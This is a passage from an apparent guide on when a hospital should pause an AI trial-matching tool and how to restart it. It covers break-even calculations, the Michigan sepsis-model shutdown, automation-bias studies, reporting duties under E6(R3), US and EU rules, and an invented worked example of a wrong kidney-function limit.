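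Continuing therefore finds 59 more eligible patients. If reviewers catch half of the false matches, it also passes 117 ineligible patients, which is 99 more than manual screening. Pausing is the better choice if those 99 matter more than the 59, which is the case once one ineligible patient passed counts for more than 59/99, or about 0.6, of an eligible patient found. In general, the break-even weight is

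59 / (234 × (1 − c) − 18)

| False matches that reviewers catch | Ineligible patients passed if the tool continues | Pausing is better if one ineligible patient passed counts for more than |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 181 | 0.36 eligible patients found |
| 50% | 117 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 59 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 23 | 11 |
| 93% | 16 | Pausing is worse at any weight |

A hospital with poor reviewers should pause even if it considers a false match fairly minor. If reviewers catch 90% of false matches, pausing makes sense only if the hospital considers passing one ineligible patient worse than losing about 11 eligible ones. Above about 92%, the tool and its reviewers find more eligible patients and pass fewer ineligible ones than manual screening.

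The decision to pause is very sensitive to the share of errors that coordinators catch, which hospitals measure poorly. When coordinators caught 21 of 30 seeded errors, the 95% interval for their catch rate ran from about 52% to 83%. The break-even weight is 0.6 at the bottom of that interval and 2.7 at the top. A hospital close to break-even would learn more from testing another 70 seeded cases than from further discussion.

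The comparison assumes that reviewers never reject an eligible patient. If they rejected 13.2% of eligible patients, as Choudhury's participants did with correct recommendations, the tool would yield 79 eligible patients instead of 91, and the break-even weight at a 50% catch rate would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. The comparison also treats all ineligible patients as equally harmful to pass, although passing a patient with a dangerous drug intolerance is plainly worse than passing one who lives too far away. Finally, it assumes that the tool still finds 91 eligible patients, which may be in doubt after a bad audit.

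It also assumes that the 600 patients whom nobody screens by hand lose their chance to enroll. If matching pauses for two weeks in a trial that recruits for three years, most of them could wait. If staff eventually screened all 1,000 by hand at the same accuracy, they would find 80 eligible patients and pass 45 ineligible ones. Pausing would then be better at any weight above 0.15, although the work would take 150 hours rather than 60. Waiting does much more harm when the trial closes next month or the patients' disease is advancing.

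A partial pause can be better than a full pause or no pause, but the hospital has to know which criterion is causing the errors. Suppose that 60 of the 117 ineligible patients whom reviewers passed failed the same criterion. The hospital stops using the tool for that criterion, and a coordinator checks it by hand for all 325 flagged patients. If each check takes 5 minutes and the coordinator catches 54 of the 60, the work takes 27 hours and leaves 63 ineligible patients passed, with all 91 eligible patients still on the list. A full pause would then be better only if passing one ineligible patient were more than 1.3 times as bad as missing one eligible patient.

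### What eligibility confirmation changes

The later steps, ending with eligibility confirmation, stop most of the ineligible patients who pass prescreening. The weight of one ineligible patient in the decision to pause therefore depends on how many get through those steps.

Suppose the later steps catch 95% of ineligible patients. Of the 99 extra ineligible patients in the example, about 94 would go through unnecessary tests and 5 would enrol. Suppose also that the team considers losing an eligible patient 20 times as bad as one wasted round of tests. Pausing is then better only if one wrong enrolment is worse than losing about 11 eligible patients. An investigator testing a toxic new cancer drug might well take that view, but few investigators would for a programme like COPILOT-HF.

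The 95% is an average over very different errors. If the errors behind the trend concern facts that no later test would reveal, such as a past drug intolerance, the later steps give little protection, so the hospital should use the weights in the table without reducing them.

Patients also drop out for reasons unrelated to eligibility. This reduces the numbers of both eligible and ineligible patients, but if both groups drop out at the same rate, the break-even weight doesn't change.

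### The sepsis model at the University of Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used AI model that warns staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which supplies electronic record systems, had built the model. In a letter, Finlayson and colleagues say that changes in the hospital's patients during the COVID-19 pandemic caused spurious alerts. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but many patients now had a fever because of the virus. The hospital's clinical AI committee, which one of the letter's writers chaired, made the decision to switch the model off.

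Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, add that the hospital acted three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, following nurses' reports of too many alerts. They also counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems. From the third week before the first case to the third week after it, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

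Nobody had shown that the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy, and they point out that cancelling planned operations had left the hospitals with sicker patients, who might set off more alerts. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious but give no figures. The pause still looks reasonable, because nurses in the first weeks of a pandemic had no time for the extra alerts even if many were right. The same reasoning applies to a matching tool that suddenly flags twice as many patients as its reviewers can check.

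Charting the daily share of patients with an alert might have revealed the change earlier, but only about a week before Michigan's pause. Across the 24 hospitals, that share was 9% or 10% in each of the eight weeks before the first case. It rose to 11% in the second week of the outbreak, 15% in the third, which would have stood out clearly, and 21% in the fourth. The number of alerts would have shown the change more slowly because the hospitals were emptying at the same time. In trial matching, too, it is better to watch the share of patients flagged than the length of the list.

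The prediction model in this case predates the current language models, and Epic has since updated it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found that its accuracy varied considerably between institutions, with few correct alerts and a heavy burden on staff. A hospital therefore can't tell from another hospital's experience whether its own tool is safe to keep running or has to stop.

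Pausing a tool is also different from abandoning it. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study from the US Veterans Health Administration, describes finding the cause of a decline in performance as a way to avoid withdrawing an algorithm too soon.

### Whether complaints are enough

Waiting for coordinators to report a problem before pausing a matching tool would take little effort, but they can only report what they notice. Complaints worked at Michigan, yet an experiment with 223 physicians suggests that people can miss a great deal.

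In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were worthless because both groups responded in the same way. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

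The first experiment involved 105 physicians. Whatever the patients' label, 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 70 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. They rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5, above the midpoint.

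In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so its true effectiveness was zero. The 118 physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47, respectively.

Part of the explanation in the first experiment may be that the physicians' own choices made the labels look right. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. The same can happen in prescreening when coordinators read only the charts the tool has matched, because every eligible patient they find then seems to confirm that the tool works. The physicians' choices can't explain the second experiment, though, because the two groups recovered equally often whatever the physicians did.

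Nobody asked the physicians to report faults, so the study doesn't measure how often they would have done so. The task was also very artificial, because they knew nothing about the disease, had no medical history to consult and weren't told how well the AI had performed in tests. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels could have been a sensible response to so much uncertainty. Participants also reported their own profession in an online survey, and nobody checked it against a register. Even so, they received immediate, correct feedback on all 60 patients, whereas a coordinator hardly ever learns whether someone the tool excluded was eligible. The heart-sound experiment supports the same conclusion, as only 6 of 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse.

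The kind of error probably explains the difference between Michigan and these experiments. A false alert interrupts a nurse, who has good reason to object. A false match similarly wastes a coordinator's time, so a sudden increase in them will probably lead to complaints. Complaints are therefore a fairly good trigger for pausing when false matches increase, but they are close to useless for missed matches, which create no extra work for anyone.

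Even frequent false alarms may go unreported if they continue long enough, because people who have learned to ignore a tool have little reason to report problems with it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, which it attributes partly to alert fatigue and workload.

Formal incident reports have the same gap. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers software that clears X-rays without a radiologist's review, much as a matching tool excludes patients without a coordinator's review. It concludes that reports of harm are unlikely to be a sufficient safeguard because staff report so few problems with medical devices. It suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images.

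Hospitals should still make it easy to complain, and Finlayson and colleagues add that whoever raises a concern should hear what came of it. A workable rule would be to audit 30 recent answers on a criterion after one complaint if the criterion is dangerous, or after three complaints in a week otherwise. Each hospital would have to adjust these starting numbers. Hospitals should never postpone the exclusion audit because a month has passed without complaints.

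## Carrying out a pause and restarting the tool

Switching off the software is the quickest part of a pause. Its earlier suggestions remain on worklists and in the diaries of staff who phone patients, and some of the people it matched may already be taking the trial drug. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* argues that a hospital shouldn't switch on a system without a defined way to switch it off. Its untested framework covers who suspends a tool and the conditions for restarting it, but gives much less detail on the hours and days in between. A hospital therefore has to work out most of those steps from the general rules for clinical trials.

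### Who may stop the tool

A coordinator who finds a dangerous error should be able to stop the tool for that criterion immediately, without anyone's permission. The investigator or a named deputy reviews the decision the same day and extends, narrows or ends the pause. An unnecessary stop adds a day of manual checking, whereas waiting for a committee that meets once a month could result in a patient receiving a drug the protocol bars them from taking. Restarting the tool should require written agreement from both the investigator and the person responsible for the tool.

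The framework also has the site suspend the tool when it meets a trigger, while the sponsor approves continued use. This is harder when the sponsor supplies the tool, because the site may control neither the model nor its updates. The site should get its right to suspend in writing before first use. Even if only the vendor can turn the tool off, staff can hide the suggestions and stop acting on them.

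Ethics approval can also delay a pause. An ethics board approves a trial's recruitment procedures, so if those procedures name the AI tool, a return to manual screening may count as a change that needs approval. Good Clinical Practice and the US drug-trial rules both let an investigator act before approval to remove an immediate hazard, but a slow rise in errors may not qualify. The simplest solution is to describe manual screening as the fallback in the original application.

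### Taking suggestions off the worklists

Staff first stop new output, including any overnight run already scheduled. They then put a hold on every suggestion that the fault could have affected, including copies outside the tool. Suggestions may have been copied into spreadsheets, emails to investigators and flags in the patient's record, or may have led to booked appointments. Someone should open a coordinator's worklist to confirm that the hold appears there, and check that the number of held suggestions matches the tool's log.

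Suggestions should stay in the system, marked as withdrawn, because the hospital needs the originals to work out whom the fault affected. The European Medicines Agency's text of E6(R3), the current edition of Good Clinical Practice, also requires changes to source records to be traceable and not to obscure the original entry.

If the fault could also have caused the tool to exclude eligible patients, staff should return anyone it may have wrongly excluded to the list of unscreened patients.

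### Which trials get manual screening first

E6(R3) calls for contingency procedures when a system failure would cut off data essential to participants' safety or trial decisions, but it leaves the hospital to decide the order of work. A reasonable rule is to start with the patients who would soonest lose their chance to join a trial, because their disease is advancing, the trial is about to close or treatment has to begin within a fixed time.

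Suppose staff have 60 hours to review charts for three trials. The first has 50 candidates and must start treatment within two weeks of diagnosis. The second, a cancer trial with 150 candidates, closes in a month. The third, a heart failure trial with 500 candidates, has three more years to recruit. At 9 minutes per chart, the first two trials take 30 hours, and the remaining 30 hours cover 200 of the heart failure patients. At 37 minutes per chart, 60 hours cover only 97 charts, enough for all 50 candidates in the first trial and 47 in the second.

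The search of coded fields, which doesn't use the language model, can usually continue during the pause. The paper or electronic checklist for manual screening has to match the current protocol, and the hospital should check this before it needs the checklist.

### Re-checking patients already matched

The re-check should go back to the last date the hospital knows the tool was working correctly, not the date someone noticed the error. For an unannounced model change, that is the day of the change. For a gradual rise in errors, it may be the date of the last audit with acceptable results, which could be weeks before anyone noticed the problem.

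Staff should first recheck patients who are enrolled or about to be treated, in order of their next dose. Someone whose first dose is tomorrow may need attention before someone who has been on treatment for a month and isn't due another dose until next week. Patients in formal screening are next, followed by those staff have called, and then those still on the worklist. A person who did not do the first review should reassess the affected criterion from the original documents, without seeing the tool's answer.

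If an enrolled participant turns out to be ineligible, stopping treatment may not be the safest course, because sudden withdrawal can also cause harm. A qualified physician on the trial team has to decide whether to stop it, with advice from the sponsor's medical staff. E6(R3) also says that participants should be told promptly about new information that may affect their willingness to continue, and someone who has taken a drug outside its safety limit would surely want to know.

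### What to record and whom to tell

The record of a pause should let an inspector reconstruct what happened. For each affected patient, the hospital keeps the model version, the data the model used, its answer, the reviewer's name and the final decision. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* lists all five items. The hospital also records who ordered the pause, when and why, and which criteria and trials it covered.

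Pausing the tool does not suspend the trial, so it doesn't trigger the duty in E6(R3) to inform participants when a trial is suspended. The reporting duties depend on the effects of the tool's errors. E6(R3) applies to medicine trials whose results are meant for regulators, so it may not cover a trial of a care programme. It also leaves many details to local law.

Under E6(R3), the investigator documents every departure from the protocol, explains the important ones and takes steps to prevent a repeat. The investigator or hospital also notifies the sponsor, and where applicable the ethics board, of computer incidents that may significantly or persistently affect trial data or system security. A false match that a coordinator catches before calling the patient would rarely meet that test. The sponsor has to look for the root cause whenever noncompliance could significantly affect participants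 or results, even if no one has been injured. If a site's significant noncompliance persists despite attempts to fix it, the sponsor should consider ending the site's part in the trial.

In the United States, federal regulation 21 CFR 312.66 requires investigators in drug trials to report promptly to the ethics board all unanticipated problems involving risk to participants or others. Section 56.108 requires boards to have procedures for reporting such problems, and serious or continuing noncompliance, to the hospital's officials and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Neither section sets a deadline in days, so the hospital should look up its own board's deadline in advance. EU law requires the sponsor to report serious breaches of a trial's protocol within seven days of learning of them.

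| Who is told | What they are told about | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Significant system incidents, and departures from the protocol | E6(R3) |
| Ethics board | In US drug trials, unanticipated problems involving risk | US regulations |
| Drug regulator | Serious noncompliance, usually through the sponsor | E6(R3) and local law; seven days in the EU |
| Participant | New information that may affect willingness to continue | E6(R3) |
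| Vendor | The fault, with examples | Good practice, or the contract |

### Whether the tool is a medical device in the United States

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains which software for health professionals is not regulated as a medical device. The guidance is non-binding, but it interprets four criteria set by statute. To be exempt, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also work with medical information, support recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and let that professional independently review the basis for those recommendations.

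A tool that reads a written heart scan report could meet the first criterion, but one that measures the ejection fraction from the scan itself would not. It is less clear whether trial matching meets the third criterion. The CITI Program, which trains research staff, lists matching patient records to clinical guidelines as an example that typically does, but a trial protocol is not a guideline for care. The FDA also counts only licensed, registered or certified people as health professionals, and some research coordinators are none of these. Even software that fails a criterion is a device only if it has a medical purpose.

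Two law firms describe relevant changes in the 6 January version of the FDA's guidance, which the 29 January document replaced. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the FDA now treats automation bias under the fourth criterion, which covers independent review. A matching tool that hides its sources would therefore be harder to defend as non-device software.

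The guidance covers whether device law applies to the tool, but not when a hospital should pause it. If the tool is a device, the hospital must also report, within ten working days, deaths and serious injuries that the tool may have caused.

### Whether trial matching is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The duties on human oversight and suspension in Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use.

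*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* argues that trial matching usually fits neither description. Matching tools normally have no medical-device purpose, and the Annex III entry on eligibility concerns essential public assistance benefits and services, assessed by or for public authorities. The Act's research exemption covers only AI built solely for research, so a commercial model used to run a trial still falls under the Act.

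This reading is probably right, but a public hospital should get legal advice. The Annex III entry expressly includes healthcare services, and someone could argue that a trial offering treatment is one. The counterargument is that nobody is entitled to a place in a trial. A vendor that markets its tool for choosing treatments may also bring it under device law. According to the same review, AI that evaluates site staff's performance would be high-risk, so a hospital should be careful about letting AI score its reviewers.

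The duties have not started, even for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows the same postponement.

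Article 14 will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, which would include hospitals. Deployers must give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If a deployer has reason to think that normal use may present a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them.

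A hospital whose tool isn't high-risk could still adopt the "reason to consider" standard, which allows a pause before anyone has proved a fault. Six months is too short a time to keep the logs, though, because many trials run for years and an inspector may ask about a match long after the patient enrolled.

### Testing the tool before it returns

The team has to find the cause before it corrects anything. If the tool missed a drug intolerance, the model may have misread the letter that mentions it, the search may not have retrieved that letter, or the letter may never have reached the tool. Rewording the question to the model would fix only a misreading. Because E6(R3) ties the amount of validation to risk, a corrected date limit needs less testing than a new model.

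The team first tests the corrected tool on a stored set of cases with settled answers, including the ones it got wrong. The set should also cover other criteria, because a change to one question or to the search can make another answer wrong. The team runs every case several times because the model's answers can vary.

The next step is **shadow running**, in which the tool works on live records while staff screen by hand without seeing its output. Someone outside the screening team compares the two sets of answers and checks the record wherever they differ. If the tool finds an eligible patient whom staff missed, or a danger to a participant, the person comparing the answers should tell the investigator that day, even though this reveals some of the tool's output. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* describes a similar supervised pilot, except that people review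 every eligibility answer from the tool while the usual process continues.

A staged restart begins with one trial or site, preferably one where a false match would do little harm and reviewers have time to spare. If the tool works there, the team restarts it in the others. If the team restarts every trial at once and the tool is still faulty, it may have to re-check the patient lists for all of them.

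Finally, the hospital uses seeded cases to measure the reviewers' catch rate again. Both the tool and the reviewers missed the original error, and weeks of manual screening may have changed how carefully the reviewers check suggestions or how readily they reject correct ones.

The review recommends agreeing on pass marks with the sponsor before testing. The marks in the table are examples, and each reflects a choice about how much risk to accept. A first trial of a toxic drug would justify stricter marks.

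| Stage | Example pass mark |
|---|---|
| Fixed cases | Every earlier failure is right in three runs, with no new errors on other criteria |
| Shadow running | No errors on the repaired criterion in 60 patients whom the fault could have affected |
| First trial back | No repeat of the fault in 100 reviewed suggestions |
| Seeded cases | Reviewers catch at least 24 of 30 planted errors and change no more than 5% of correct suggestions |

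A team that catches only 70% of errors on average would still reach the mark of 24 out of 30 about one time in six, while a team that averages exactly 80% would miss it about four times in ten. Using 100 seeded cases would distinguish the two teams more reliably, but it would delay the restart.

### A kidney-function limit that changed

In an invented example, a trial tests a cancer drug that the kidneys clear from the body. Its protocol measures kidney function by eGFR, a blood test estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. Lower numbers mean weaker kidneys. The protocol originally required an eGFR of at least 45, but the sponsor amended it to require at least 60 after the drug built up in some participants.

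The last approval for the amendment reaches the hospital on Monday 7 September. E6(R3) allows a site to activate such an update only once it has the necessary approvals, so loading the new limit earlier would also have been wrong. But nobody is assigned to load it, and the tool keeps using the old eGFR limit of 45. On 28 September, a coordinator who has just read the amendment sees a patient with an eGFR of 52 marked as meeting the criterion. The tool has matched 14 patients in those three weeks.

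She stops the tool's kidney check for that trial and calls the investigator. The tool keeps checking the other criteria, because the cause is already clear and doesn't affect them. Staff put all 14 patients on hold and, for every other trial, compare the tool's protocol version with the approved one.

| Position on 28 September | Patients | eGFR from 45 to 59 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| On treatment | 2 | 1 | New blood test today; the investigator decides on the next dose |
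| Enrolled, first dose tomorrow | 1 | 1 | No dose |
| In formal screening | 3 | 1 | Screening stops for the ineligible patient |
| Called, no consent yet | 5 | 1 | The team calls again to explain |
| On the worklist | 3 | 1 | Removed before any call |

Five of the 14 patients are below the new eGFR limit of 60. The one due for a first dose tomorrow has an eGFR of 57, and a repeat test might reach 60 because results vary from day to day. The hospital cannot decide overnight whether a repeat counts, because that is up to the protocol and the sponsor.

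Formal screening should have stopped the two ineligible patients who enrolled, because it includes a new blood test. The test results were correct, but staff compared them with the old limit of 45 because they had copied the screening checklist from the tool. The coordinators had made the same mistake earlier because their review screen also showed 45. A later check gives little protection if its limit comes from the system being checked.

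The list of 14 also leaves out six patients who matched before 7 September but had not enrolled by then, so the new limit applied to them too. One of them has an eGFR of 55, enrolled on 15 September and has had two doses. A search limited to matches from the three weeks would have missed him. The investigator also assesses him that day, and the number of ineligible participants rises from two to three.

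The investigator documents three departures from the protocol and reports them to the sponsor. Two of the three participants took the drug despite a safety limit, so the sponsor should treat those departures as important and consider whether they are a serious breach. At an American hospital, the investigator would be wise to report them promptly to the ethics board as well. The team also tells all three participants what happened.

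If the amendment had lowered the limit from 60 to 45, all 14 matches would have met the kidney criterion. The tool would instead have excluded eligible patients with results from 45 to 59, and staff would have had to search the exclusions for them.

Changing the limit from 45 to 60 takes a minute but would not fix the cause. The hospital names one person, with a deputy, to load amendments, and blocks the tool from running a trial if its protocol version differs from the approved one. The review screen and the screening checklist now take their limits from the approved protocol.

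Only five of the 14 patients are useful for testing the correction, because the other nine pass under either limit. The team adds invented results of 44, 45, 59 and 60, plus a chart with an older result of 65 and a newer one of 52, and the tool gets them all right.

For the shadow run, the team needs 60 live patients with kidney results from 45 to 59. If one patient in ten falls in that range, finding them at random would mean screening about 600 charts, or 90 hours at 9 minutes each. A search of coded laboratory results finds 60 directly, and checking them takes at most 9 hours. The tool wrongly passes two of them because it uses an older result from a clinic letter instead of the latest laboratory result. This is a different fault from the one that caused the pause, but the pass mark was no errors, so the kidney check stays manual.

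The team changes the tool to take the result directly from the laboratory system, repeats the fixed cases and runs another 60 patients in shadow mode, this time with no errors. By the rule of three, the true error rate among such patients could still be as high as 5%. The investigator accepts this because each patient will have a new blood test, now compared with the right limit, before treatment. The team turns the kidney check back on on 19 October, and over the next six weeks the coordinators' ordinary queue includes 30 seeded cases, some of them with an outdated limit.
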